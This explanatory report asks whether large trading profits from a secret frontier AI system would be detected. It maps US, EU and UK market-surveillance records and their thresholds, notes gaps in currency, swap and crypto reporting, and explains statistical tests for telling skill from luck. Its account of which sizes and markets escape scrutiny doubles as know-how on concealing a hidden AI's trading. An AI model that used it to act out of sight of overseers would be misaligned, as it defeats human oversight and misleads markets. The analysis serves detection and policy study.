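# How visible sudden large trading profits are to regulators, brokers, trading partners and the press

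## The question and who sees a trade

Exchanges, brokers and regulators keep records of nearly every trade in listed shares and search them for fraud, manipulation and insider trading (trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty, or as a given country's law otherwise defines it). This is called market surveillance, and it usually targets dishonest people. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently considered a different case, in which a frontier AI developer (one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems) trades with a system that nobody outside the company knows about, or a few people inside the company do so on their own account. The profits might be large and sudden. The question is who would notice them, at what size, and whether anyone who noticed would work out that an AI system was behind them.

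In either version, a capable system must exist for some time before the public hears of it. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives a rough guess of three to nine months for the usual gap between a new capability and its announcement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) According to the essay, a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know about the newest systems, and leaders will want to stay silent for longer as the systems improve.

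A company might also trade because it needs money for research. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how a developer could pay for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field. The essay treats costs from $70 million to $2 trillion as plausible and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. One source of funds it suggests is quantitative finance, which is trading based on mathematical models. The developer could give trading firms limited access to its AI models or compete with those firms directly. The cost estimate is very rough, but it implies that a company might have to make tens of billions of dollars to fund its research through trading, while an employee could get rich on a few million.

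The same essay lists ways such a secret could come out without anyone looking at a market. Employees talk, foreign intelligence services spy, and large data centres show up on satellite pictures. The author does not think any of these is decisive and rates a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible".

### Mollick's two claims

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who studies how AI affects work, entrepreneurship and education. In September 2024, he suggested that traders would be the first to know about a superhuman AI, because their strategies would stop working.

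A trading strategy earns money from a regularity in prices, such as a share's tendency to recover in the hour after a big fund has sold it. Whoever buys first takes the gain and, by buying, pushes the price back up. If a newcomer spots the regularity sooner or measures it more exactly, the price has already corrected by the time the older firm trades, and the older firm's returns shrink even though its own programs have not changed.

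If Jane Street's allegations are right, something close to this happened in 2024 without a superhuman machine. The trading firm sued Millennium, a hedge fund company, and two traders who had moved there from Jane Street, Schadewald and Spottiswood. According to *Jane Street Wants Its Secrets Back*, a column on the lawsuit, Schadewald left on 7 February and Jane Street's profits from the strategy had collapsed by March, allegedly because Millennium was now trading on the same anomaly. Jane Street noticed within weeks, and it had suspects because it knew who had resigned. A firm that lost its edge to an unknown machine would have no such lead, and strategies often stop making money for ordinary reasons.

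Mollick's other claim dates from March 2026. The fullest quotation is in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret for Financial Market* (2026), a machine-written article. He argued that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI. The first lab to have one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", he argued, because trading would earn more than selling access to the model. The two claims are compatible, because the lab could say nothing while the traders it beats discover that something has changed. Mollick's short posts do not settle whether those traders would also discover what had changed.

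People who build trading systems have their own reasons to expect successful traders to keep quiet. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a 2026 commentary, reports that publicised attempts to trade with large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) had so far done no better than chance on new data. Its author expects anyone who does succeed to stop talking about it, since a working strategy in a competitive market is worth more than publicity. The poor results come from amateur projects, some of which did little more than ask ChatGPT what to buy. They are weak evidence about what hedge funds do in private, and even weaker evidence about a system that no outsider has used.

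### The path of an order

A *position* is the amount of an asset that a trader holds or owes. *Leverage* means trading with borrowed money, or through contracts that need only a small deposit, which makes gains and losses larger relative to the trader's own money. In a *short sale*, a trader borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them, making a profit if the price has dropped. An *option* gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until a fixed date. A *future* commits both sides to trade an asset on a later date at a price they agree on now.

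The same forecast can produce very different profits with these tools. For example, a trader with $1 million might expect a $100 share to reach $105.

- Buying the share outright earns $50,000.
- Borrowing another $4 million and buying $5 million worth earns $250,000, less interest. A fall of 20% would wipe out the trader's own money.
- If an option to buy at $102 costs $1 per share, $1 million pays for options on a million shares. Should the share stand at $105 when they expire, each is worth $3, and the profit is $2 million. Should it stand at $102 or below, the whole million is gone.

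All three cases look like $1 million to an observer who watches cash transfers, but one who watches positions sees a position covering 10,000, 50,000 or a million shares, depending on the case.

In a US example, a small company owned by three employees of an AI developer tells its online broker to buy 2,000 shares of a listed manufacturer.

The broker knows the client best. It has the company's name, address and tax number, the names of the people who opened the account, and the account's balance, past trades and running profit. Its software checks each order against the client's cash and credit before sending it. But the broker's records do not show accounts that the same people hold elsewhere.

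American brokers send many of their small clients' orders to a *market maker*, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell shares and earns the gap between the two prices. The market maker sees which share is being traded, the quantity, whether the order is to buy or sell, and which broker sent it, but normally not the client's name. It sells the 2,000 shares from its own holdings, which makes it the client's trading partner, or *counterparty*. It can also watch the price afterwards, and if the price keeps rising after such sales, it has reason to think that someone behind those orders knows more than it does.

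The broker may instead send the order to an exchange, where a computer pairs it with a waiting offer to sell. The exchange sees a code for the broker on each side, and other traders see prices and quantities. Whichever route the order takes, the price, size and time of the trade appear on a public data feed, usually within seconds, without the client's name.

The trade then goes to the clearing house, which steps between the two brokers and guarantees that each will get what the other owes. It adds up everything each broker has bought and sold in a given share, and only the difference changes hands on the following business day. The 2,000 shares are counted in the broker's total, so the clearing house knows a lot about what brokers owe but very little about their clients.

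The last group, the regulators, consists of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that supervises brokers under the SEC's oversight. Brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the US database of every order and trade in listed shares and options. Officials can use those reports to reconstruct each step of an order, then ask the broker for the client's details. They can also compare records from different brokers, which no single broker can do.

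Each party therefore knows only part of the trade. The market maker knows its own loss but not the client's name. The client's broker knows the name and the profit, but may not know how the client chose the share. A hedge fund may place orders through several brokers and bring them together at a *prime broker*, a bank or broker that lends to a fund, holds its assets and settles its trades. The prime broker can then see the portfolio, while the others see only single orders.

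### Five stages of being noticed

To ask whether anyone would "notice" a profit is to run together five different things.

1. **Recorded.** Data on the trade exist somewhere a regulator or firm can retrieve them.
2. **Flagged.** A person or program has picked the trading out for a closer look.
3. **Identified.** Whoever is looking knows which person or company controls the trading.
4. **Public.** Anyone can learn of the profit or the position, through a filing, a court paper or the press.
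5. **Explained.** Observers have found the true source of the profit, for instance an undisclosed AI system.

Knowledge of a trading profit can stop at any point between the trade record and the press. An amateur who makes $3,000 on a lucky option leaves a record that nobody opens. A bank that doubts a client's gains can send the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report. The bank and the authorities then know who the client is, but the public learns nothing.

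In March 2026 someone placed very large bets ahead of President Trump's posts about Iran and, by press accounts, kept winning. The timing was enough to flag the trades, and commentators asked publicly who was behind them but could not say. The case shows that the stages can happen out of order, since the bets were public before any outsider had identified the trader. It also shows the need to specify who has identified a trader, because a regulator, unlike a newspaper, can ask a broker for a client's name.

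The Jane Street lawsuit is an example of a profit that was public but unexplained. The public court papers described a very lucrative anomaly that the firm had found, but the name of the market was blacked out. *Jane Street Wants Its Secrets Back* could only infer that the strategy was fairly simple, because the departed traders had allegedly set it up again quickly. Within days of the complaint, a hearing revealed that the market was Indian options.

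### The exposure argument and its opposite

The belief that a secret AI system could not make a fortune by trading without giving itself away depends on one premise for each stage.

1. *Recorded:* large profits require orders, and brokers and exchanges keep data on orders.
2. *Flagged:* the results of a superhuman trader would be so large, so steady or so well timed that some person or program would pick them out.
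3. *Identified:* some broker knows who controls the account, and whoever flagged the trading can get the name.
4. *Public:* profits of that size reach the outside world through a mandatory filing, a lawsuit or a journalist.
5. *Explained:* once people know that an AI developer or its staff are winning on this scale, they will conclude that an undisclosed system is doing the trading.

The argument depends on all five premises holding, which is less likely than it feels, even when each premise is likely. If each has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. This figure is only an illustration, and other routes to discovery would add to it. For example, an employee could reveal the system even if nobody had looked at its trades. Fewer than five premises may also be enough, depending on who has to find out. A government agency could trace the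 profits to an AI developer and draw the right conclusion without the press.

Mollick's remark about failing strategies is a version of the flagging premise in which rival traders take the place of the surveillance department. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What are the chances that superhuman agents are already*, uses the same argument to suggest a way of searching for hidden AI. Its author wonders whether early superhuman systems might already be at work in secret, and proposes looking for them among anonymous investors whose accounts beat the market with unusual insight and timing. A reply objects that anyone running such a system would want to avoid being obvious. If so, failing to find a spectacular anonymous account would be only weak evidence that no such system exists.

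The opposing argument is that securities law forbids particular kinds of conduct, not large profits, and that surveillance programs look for signs of that conduct. Examples include buying options just before a takeover and spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies automated trading, described the contest to the Future of Life Institute as one between manipulators and systems that hunt for "market bad behavior". A machine that forecasts well from public information need not leave any such signs. If a reviewer opens a file on it, they will ask whether the client had inside information or misled the market, and will close the file if the client did neither.

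Wellman added that agencies such as the SEC were "really outgunned as far as the technology goes". The remark is undated and probably old, but the opposing argument does not depend on it, because a regulator with perfect technology and the same list of offences would still have no reason to pursue an honest forecaster.

The premise that large profits become public is open to a similar doubt. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, disclose less about their finances and operations than listed companies do. While a developer stays private, its trading gains could be recorded in accounts that its investors see but the public does not.

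The claim that profits from skill pass regulatory scrutiny has two limits. First, it covers only legitimate trading. Employees who secretly traded on their employer's confidential information could be in breach of a duty to that employer and so fall under insider trading law. Second, it covers only regulators, and other parties watch trades too. A market maker that loses money to a client has a reason to find out why even if the client is honest, and a bank that must ask where a client's wealth came from has to ask honest clients too.

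## What regulators record, and from what size

A large trading profit in US shares or options almost certainly leaves records that officials can retrieve, so the first premise of the exposure argument is the safest of the five. It is less safe for currencies, some swaps and crypto. The records cover orders, positions and funds. None of the reporting duties below starts at a set level of profit, and in most of the databases officials have to calculate a trader's profit themselves.

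### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The CAT has no minimum size and includes even orders for one share. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers and exchanges must report the receipt of an order, each routing from one firm to another, and every change, cancellation and execution. In the example of the 2,000 shares, the online broker reports that it received the order and passed it to a market maker, and the market maker reports that it received and filled it. FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), runs the database and links these reports under one order number. The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, roughly ten times the yearly volume anticipated in the 2016 plan for the system.

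The reported items do not include profit. To calculate it, an analyst has to match a customer's purchases with later sales and value whatever remains unsold. The result will be wrong if the customer bought the shares before the stored records begin, or holds a contract elsewhere that offsets the gain.

The CAT identifies each customer by a code. The broker runs the customer's tax number through a formula and submits only the result. A separate part of the CAT transforms that result again to produce the CAT Customer ID. A person with accounts at four brokers has the same ID at all four, but none of the brokers knows the ID. Each broker also assigns a separate code to every account, and a table in the CAT matches customers to accounts.

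The SEC treats both the account holder and anyone whose trading instructions the broker may accept as customers. If one of the three employees in the earlier example places the company's orders and also trades through a personal account, the same personal ID should appear on both accounts, and a regulator can see the connection without knowing any names. To find out who owns the company, the regulator would need the broker's files, because the CAT does not hold that information.

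To get a customer's name, officials take the account codes linked to the customer ID and ask the brokers that reported them. Officials can also request trades in a particular security through a system called electronic blue sheets. They specify the security and a period, and each broker returns its customers' executed trades, usually within ten business days. For each trade, the broker also provides the customer's name, address, tax number and employer, and the date the account was opened.

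The employer's name is directly relevant when the traders are insiders at an AI developer. If five accounts with remarkably well-timed trades belong to people who listed the same laboratory as their employer, regulators can see the pattern in one column of the reply. If an account is in a company's name, they must also identify the people behind the company. Blue sheets omit orders that never led to a trade, so they are poorly suited to finding spoofing, but they are adequate for measuring profit because only executed trades make money.

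Officials can also start with a person and find the trades. An official who has a customer's tax number can look up the customer ID, then the orders that customer placed through any American broker. A regulator with a reason to look could therefore reconstruct a developer's trading after the developer had announced its system, even if nobody flagged it at the time.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

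The CAT used to hold names too. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individuals with US tax numbers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (13 January 2026) extended the change to everyone else, including foreigners and companies, and provided for deleting details already in the database.

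Supporters of the cut argue that a database with the name and trades of every American investor attracts hackers, and that regulators can still get a name from the broker when they need one. One opponent of the CAT told the SEC that the earlier collection of personal details violated the constitutional right to privacy. The argument against the cut is that getting names from brokers is slower and less reliable. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, supported the removal but complained that nobody had settled "how regulators plan to identify a person engaged in problematic trading activity". Blue sheets do not carry the CAT's customer or account codes, so an official who finds a suspicious code has to send the broker a manual request. FINRA is considering an electronic system for these requests.

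On 27 March 2026, a second SEC order, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), allowed the operators to delete CAT data after three years. The original plan had required six years, and an exemption in September 2025 had already reduced that to five. Brokers will also stop sending the CAT the numbers that the SEC gives to large traders and the international codes that identify companies.

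Cost was the main reason. The CAT's first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, compared with an estimate of $55.8 million a year when the SEC approved the plan in 2016. The operators pointed out that between January and November 2025, only 2% of searches with the main query tool concerned trades more than three years old. The SEC conceded that officials sometimes need old data, because the limitation period for federal securities fraud is generally five years. It accepted the loss of this data because officials can download it before deletion or ask brokers, whose own record-keeping duties do not change.

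The concession matters most when investigators have no suspect. In the fourth year, an investigator who knows the broker can still get the trades, but one who hopes to find an unknown trader by comparing thousands of accounts across brokers no longer has the best tool for doing so. This probably matters little for finding a hidden AI system. If AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months between a capability and its announcement is about right, the records will still be available for years after the announcement.

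On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the CAT, which the exchanges and FINRA jointly own. The proposal would abolish the rule that obliges them to run it, but they and the brokers would still have to report substantially the same information, directly to the SEC or a body it appoints. The terms of the asset transfer, the future operator and the timing remain open, according to a summary by the law firm Katten in the National Law Review. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*, published before the proposal, put the likely date of any change at late 2027 or after. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the *Federal Register*.

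Very little of this would change what officials can see of a trader. But the proposed rule would limit the use of CAT data to authorised regulatory staff with a regulatory purpose, so a government office that was worried about secret AI systems but had no role in supervising markets could not simply search the database for them.

### Large traders in shares and options

Rule 13h-1 is the nearest thing in American share trading to an alert based on size. It defines a *large trader* as anyone who controls trading of at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. Purchases and sales both count, as do trades by companies the person controls. A large trader must file Form 13H, which is confidential and covers its identity, affiliates and operations, and describes its trading strategies in general terms. The SEC issues the trader a number,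 which the trader gives to each of its brokers.

These limits are based on how much someone trades, which is a poor guide to how much they earn. A fast trading program that makes five cents on every $100 it trades will earn only $100,000 from trading $200 million in a month. An investor who holds positions for longer may earn much more while trading much less.

Leverage changes the result again, because the rule counts options on a share at the value of the underlying shares. Of the traders with $1 million in the earlier example, the one who buys 10,000 shares outright is far below the daily limit. The one who spends the money on options on a million $100 shares has traded $100 million by the rule's measure and is a large trader from the first day. These options also appear in a separate record, the Large Options Position Report. Brokers must report any customer who holds 200 or more contracts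 on the same side of the market in one share, and options on a million shares make 10,000 contracts. Regulators get these positions at the start and end of each day, by customer and account.

Rule 13h-1's weakness is that it relies on large traders to come forward. As a backstop, brokers must watch for customers who pass a limit without having registered. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that this approach is "ineffective" because no broker can see what a customer trades elsewhere. The group suggested that the SEC instead use the CAT to add up each customer ID's trades and check whether a large-trader number was on file. The March 2026 order then removed large-trader numbers from the CAT. In its April concept release, the SEC asked whether the check could still work without them.

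The same release raised the possibility of limits five times as high, at 10 million shares or $100 million in a day, and 100 million shares or $1 billion in a month. Higher limits would matter for an employee who makes a few million dollars, but hardly at all for a company that wants to pay for an intelligence explosion. Even with a very generous profit of 1% of everything it traded, the company would have to trade $1 trillion to make $10 billion.

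### Futures: positions and operators

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for futures and most swaps, collects daily reports from brokers and clearing firms on customers with large end-of-day positions. A customer is included once their position reaches a level that the agency sets for each commodity. For US crude oil, the level is 350 contracts of 1,000 barrels each, worth $28 million at $80 a barrel. Once a customer reaches the level in one delivery month, the report covers all of that customer's futures and options in the commodity. The broker names the account's owner and controller, and the CFTC can require the trader to fill in another form about its business and affiliates. The CFTC says these reported positions usually make up 70% to 90% of all open contracts in a market.

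Regulators can easily estimate a profit from position reports. If a trader holds 1,000 oil contracts on both Monday and Tuesday evening, and the price rises $3 a barrel in between, the gain is $3 million and the regulator already has the trader's name. This method fails for a trader who buys and sells within the day and ends it with no position. For such trading, the CFTC has the exchanges' records of individual trades and separate forms identifying accounts with heavy daily volume.

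The exchanges also record who placed each order. CME Group, the largest American futures exchange company, requires every electronic order to carry an operator identifier, known as Tag 50 after the number of its field in the order message. It identifies the person who entered the order or, if a program entered it, the person or team that runs the program. If thirty traders at a firm share one account, their orders therefore carry thirty different identifiers. Investigators looking into well-timed futures trades, as in the 2026 inquiry into oil futures, can use these identifiers to trace trades from the account to the desk that placed them.

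Another field in the message marks the order as manual or automated. This field is nearly useless for finding a superhuman machine, because programs send a large share of all futures orders. An undisclosed AI system would carry the same mark as a trend-following formula from the 1980s.

### Private funds

Form PF is the one American record in this group that contains returns. SEC-registered advisers that manage at least $150 million in private funds, such as hedge funds, must file it confidentially. They report each fund's size, borrowing, investors and performance, including monthly figures if they calculate them. Most file once a year, within four months of the end of their financial year. Advisers with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter and give more detail on positions and risk.

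A fund with impossible-looking results would therefore report them to the government itself, though perhaps more than a year after the trades. Form PF requires faster reporting of large losses. Since December 2023, large hedge fund advisers have had to report within 72 hours if one of their bigger funds loses 20% or more over ten business days. A 20% gain does not trigger this report. Form PF is meant to warn regulators of dangers to the financial system, and unusually large profits are not an obvious danger of that kind.

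In February 2024 the SEC and the CFTC adopted a longer version of the form. It would have required funds that value their positions daily to report the volatility of their returns. Together with the returns, this would have given officials most of what they need to calculate a *Sharpe ratio*, which is the yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by the yearly volatility of that return. A very high ratio is one of the more unusual results a superhuman trader might produce. Officials can still estimate volatility from twelve monthly returns, but much less precisely than from daily figures.

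That version has never become compulsory. In April 2026 the CFTC and SEC proposed to drop the volatility question and to raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. They had not adopted the proposal by 31 August, when they issued *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026). It moved the compliance date for the 2024 version from 1 October 2026 to 1 July 2027 while they considered comments on the proposal. Until then advisers may keep using the old form. The agencies acknowledged that if something serious happens in the markets in the meantime, officials will not have the additional information.

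Under the higher threshold, the filings would no longer cover the funds where a sudden success is easiest to spot. Suppose an adviser's only fund grows from $100 million to $300 million in a year through trading gains alone. Under the present rule, those gains would require the adviser to start filing, and its first form would cover the year in which it made them. With a threshold of $1 billion, officials would have to learn of the gains from other records.

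Form PF also applies only to advisers to private funds. An AI developer that traded its own cash would have no fund to report on, so its profits, whatever their size, would normally not appear on the form. The developer's orders would still be in the CAT and its futures positions in the CFTC's reports.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European regulators collect less information about orders than American regulators do, but more about the people trading. Since 2018, investment firms have had to report every executed trade in a covered instrument, whatever its size, to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. The United Kingdom kept these rules when it left the European Union, and firms there report to the Financial Conduct Authority. The report identifies a company by an international code and a private client by name, date of birth and a national identifier such as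 a passport number. A British official who flags a trade can therefore see the client's name in the same record, while an American official has to ask the broker. Exchanges keep records of orders that never led to a trade, and the regulator can request them.

The European report also has a field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision inside the reporting firm. For an algorithm, the firm enters a code of its own choosing. This code distinguishes the firm's algorithms from one another, whereas the mark on CME's futures orders shows only that an order was automated. The code does not show what the algorithm is or how good it is. The field covers only the firm's own decisions, so when a client decides with the help of an AI system and sends the firm an order, the report shows the client.

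### Where the records are thinner

The CAT does not cover bonds. In the US, dealers report bond trades to separate systems, and officials again use blue sheets to get customers' names.

Swaps are harder to trace. In a *total return swap*, a bank pays a client the gains on a share that the client does not own, and the client pays the bank for any losses. The bank often buys the share to protect itself. The CAT then shows the bank's purchase, while the client appears only in a report on the swap, which goes to a different database. American dealers have had to report swaps on single shares only since November 2021. To link the client to the purchase, an official has to combine the two sets of records, and contracts between two foreign parties may appear in neither.

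Spot currency trading, the exchange of one currency for another at today's price, is the largest gap. It came to about $3 trillion a day in the Bank for International Settlements' survey of April 2025. No American agency keeps a trade-by-trade database of it, and the European transaction reports leave it out. Banks and trading platforms keep their own records, which an authority can request if it knows whom to ask. Records of a large currency profit therefore exist, but no official can search the whole market for it as the SEC can with shares.

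Crypto exchanges in lightly regulated countries are similar, but the request also has to cross a border and may go unanswered. Such an exchange usually records trades in its private ledger, and only deposits and withdrawals appear on a public blockchain. Decentralised exchanges record the trades themselves on the blockchain, so anyone can watch an account grow, but its owner may be unknown.

| Regime | Trigger | What is seen | By whom |
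|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Any order in a listed US share or option | Every step of the order, under a customer code without a name | SEC, FINRA, exchanges |
| Electronic blue sheets | A regulator's request | Executed trades with name, address, tax number and employer | SEC, FINRA, exchanges |
| Large Options Position Report | 200 contracts on the same side in one share | Daily positions by customer and account | SEC, FINRA, exchanges |
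| Rule 13h-1 and Form 13H | 2 million shares or $20 million a day; 20 million shares or $200 million a month | The trader's identity, affiliates and operations | SEC |
| CFTC large-trader reports | A level for each commodity, such as 350 crude oil contracts | Daily positions, with the account's owner and controller | CFTC |
| Tag 50 | Any electronic order on CME Group's exchanges | A code for the person or team behind the order | The exchange; CFTC |
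| Form PF | $150 million in private funds (proposed: $1 billion) | Fund size, borrowing and returns | SEC, CFTC and the federal council that monitors financial stability |
| US swap reports | Any swap within the US rules | Terms of the contract and codes for the parties | CFTC; SEC for swaps on single shares |
| EU and UK transaction reports | Any executed trade in a covered instrument | The trade, the client's identity, and a code if the firm's algorithm decided | National regulators |
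| Spot currency | No general reporting duty | Whatever the bank or platform has stored | The bank or platform; authorities on request |
| Offshore crypto exchanges | Depends on the country | The exchange's private ledger; transfers on public blockchains | The exchange; anyone, for the blockchain part |

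## When profits are too regular or too large to be luck

To tell whether a recorded profit is anomalous, someone has to compare it with what other traders earn or with what luck alone would produce. A profit can be anomalous in three senses.

- *Large in dollars.* The profit is far bigger than traders of that kind usually make in the same period.
- *Large for the capital used.* The trader has a very high abnormal return, which is the return above what the market and the risks taken would have produced.
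- *Too regular for the risk taken.* The Sharpe ratio is so high, over so long a record, that a trader without skill would hardly ever match it.

Suppose an engineer's $100,000 account earns $10,000 in a year when the risk-free rate is 4%, and the account's yearly volatility is only 1.2%. Its Sharpe ratio is (10 − 4) / 1.2 = 5, which is extraordinary. The profit itself would be unlikely to attract attention, because $10,000 is a modest sum and a share index returns 10% in many ordinary years. If the returns follow a bell curve, the account loses money on about three days in ten but has a losing month only about once in ten years.

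The trader in the earlier example who put $1 million into options and made $2 million had a return of 200%, but nobody can judge regularity from that single bet. A pension fund that earns 8% on $50 billion makes $4 billion, though its trustees may consider that return slightly low.

Leverage can raise the return on capital without any extra skill. If the engineer borrows $400,000 at the risk-free rate and trades the same way with five times as much money, the account earns $34,000 after interest. The return above the risk-free rate rises from 6% to 30% and the volatility from 1.2% to 6%, so the Sharpe ratio is still 5. The ratio is therefore a better guide to skill than the return, provided that the volatility captures the risk.

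### How long luck can last

A high Sharpe ratio over a week may be luck, while a modest one over thirty years probably is not. The standard test combines the ratio with the length of the record. Say that a trader beats the risk-free rate by *m* a year on average, with yearly volatility *v*, so that the Sharpe ratio is S = m / v. Over T years the gains add up to m × T. Good and bad days partly cancel out, so the chance variation in the total grows more slowly, to v × √T. Dividing the gains by the chance variation gives

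t = S × √T

The t-statistic is the distance, in standard deviations, between a trader's record and the zero that a trader without skill should expect. A trader without skill gets a t of 2 or more about 2.3% of the time and a t of 4.5 or more about once in 300,000 times. A trader with twice the Sharpe ratio reaches a given t in a quarter of the time.

| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach t = 2 | Time to reach t = 4.5 |
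|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 20.25 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 5.1 years |
| 3 | 112 trading days | 2.25 years |
| 5 | 40 trading days | 204 trading days |
| 10 | 10 trading days | 51 trading days |

These times apply to a trader whose results match the stated ratio exactly. A trader whose true ratio is 3 will have had some good or bad luck, and so has only about an even chance of reaching 4.5 by 2.25 years.

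An observer could therefore rule out luck in about ten weeks for a superhuman trader with a ratio of 10, but only with daily figures. The client's broker has those figures, while Form PF would show at most two or three monthly returns for the same period.

The test assumes that each day's return is independent of the previous day's. This is often untrue of funds that hold rarely traded assets, because they update prices slowly and so spread one large move over several days. If 30% of each day's return carries over into the next, a Sharpe ratio of 3 calculated from daily figures is really about 2.2. The test also assumes that the trader's average return and volatility stay the same, and that returns roughly follow a bell curve. A short record gives only a rough estimate of volatility. Allowing for this makes a test statistic of 4.5 over 51 days about six times as likely to arise by luck.

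A trader can beat the risk-free rate without skill. Someone who holds a share index with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 will reach t = 2 after 25 years. To look for skill, an analyst should first subtract the market's return, then test the abnormal returns that remain.

### The problem of many accounts

The odds above apply to an account that the observer chose before seeing its results. But someone who searches for unusual traders, as the SEC has done with hedge fund returns, picks accounts because of their results.

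Among 10,000 accounts whose owners have no skill, about 230 will have a Sharpe ratio of 2 or more over one year by luck alone, even though the odds against any given account doing so are more than forty to one. If the threshold is raised to a Sharpe ratio of 4.5 (t = 4.5), the expected number of lucky accounts falls to about 0.03, or roughly one in every thirty groups of that size. But a regulator that ran the test on ten million accounts should still expect about 34. If it repeated the test every evening, the number would rise, because each account would have more chances to reach the threshold by luck.

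*Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) distinguishes the chance of at least one false alarm from the share of alarms that are false. An investor putting money into the single best strategy should worry about the chance of any false alarm, while an investigator with a list of names cares more about how many are worth an interview. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 traders are skilled enough to pass any test. With a bar of t = 2, the investigator gets about 247 names, 92% of them traders who were merely lucky. With a bar of t = 4.5, nearly every name belongs to a skilled trader.

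### Correcting for many attempts

Traders face the same problem when they choose a strategy. They usually *backtest* an idea by applying its rules to past prices, and someone who backtests hundreds of useless ideas will find a few that look brilliant. Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay wrote about this bias in 1990, and *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) lists later corrections for it. One widely used correction is the *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014.

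They first ask how well the best of N useless strategies would do. The expected Sharpe ratio of that lucky winner is approximately

S₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies. The threshold S₀ rises with the number of trials and falls with the length of the record, because chance affects the Sharpe ratio less over a long record.

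*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows how high the bar can get. Its researchers had logged 545 trials and had only 139 days of test data, so the term in square brackets is about 3.1 and √V is about 0.085. That puts the bar at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. If a trader showed investors a Sharpe ratio of 4 from such a search, it would be no better than the result expected from luck. The same formula applies to trading accounts, where the luckiest of 10,000 unskilled traders should have a ratio of about 3.9 after one year.

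The second step asks how convincingly a strategy clears the bar:

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g × S + (k − 1) × S² / 4)]

S and S₀ are now daily ratios and n is the number of daily returns. The skewness g is negative when the extreme days are mostly losses, and the kurtosis k is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme days are more common. Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the best of N useless strategies would rarely have done so well.

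*Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) applies this to a strategy for Chinese shares with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.63 over 756 days. Uncorrected, t is about 2.8, which luck would produce about once in 400 times. The researchers had tried about 50 versions and set the threshold for the Sharpe ratio at 0.93. They report a deflated ratio of 97.8%, but the formula gives only about 88% with the inputs they list. At 88%, the best of 50 useless versions would do as well about one time in eight.

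In a second example, *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested a strategy of betting that PepsiCo's and Coca-Cola's share prices would move back together after drifting apart. The best of 901 versions had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, a clear failure, so its performance could easily have been luck.

N is the weak point of the method, because researchers rarely remember every idea they dropped, and an AI system can test thousands. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of strategies that language models devise, therefore has the software log every version it tests. Attempts also resemble one another, so fifty variants of one idea count as far fewer than fifty independent tries. For this reason, *VST* (2026) treats the bar for its 852 overlapping portfolios as an upper limit, and *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for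 South African Markets* (2019) groups similar strategies and counts the groups.

An outsider examining a real account usually does not need to know how many strategies the trader backtested, because profits made after the trader has settled on a strategy and put money into it are a fresh test. The outsider must instead count the accounts searched before this one stood out. Accounts also resemble one another, so lucky results come in clusters. In a year when chip shares double, for example, thousands of people who own them look skilled at the same time.

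### Fat tails and hidden risks

Market returns have *fat tails*, meaning that very large gains and losses are more common than a bell curve predicts. At low Sharpe ratios this barely affects the deflated ratio. In the PepsiCo and Coca-Cola study, adjusting for the shape of the returns changed the Sharpe ratio only from 0.28 to 0.281. At very high ratios, which need the fewest days to show skill, the effect can be large because the terms for skewness and kurtosis grow with S. For a trader with a yearly ratio of 10 over 51 days, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, the denominator in the second formula is about 2.4, which reduces t from about 4.5 to about 1.9.

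No formula can correct for a loss that has not happened yet. A strategy that gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 99% in the remaining month has an average return of zero. Yet it has a 79% chance of getting through two years without the bad month, and in that case its returns show no volatility and its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite. Selling insurance against rare disasters works like this, as does selling certain options. An observer who saw only the returns would rank such a trader above any honest trader, however skilled, but a prime broker, which sees the positions, could work out what a crash would cost.

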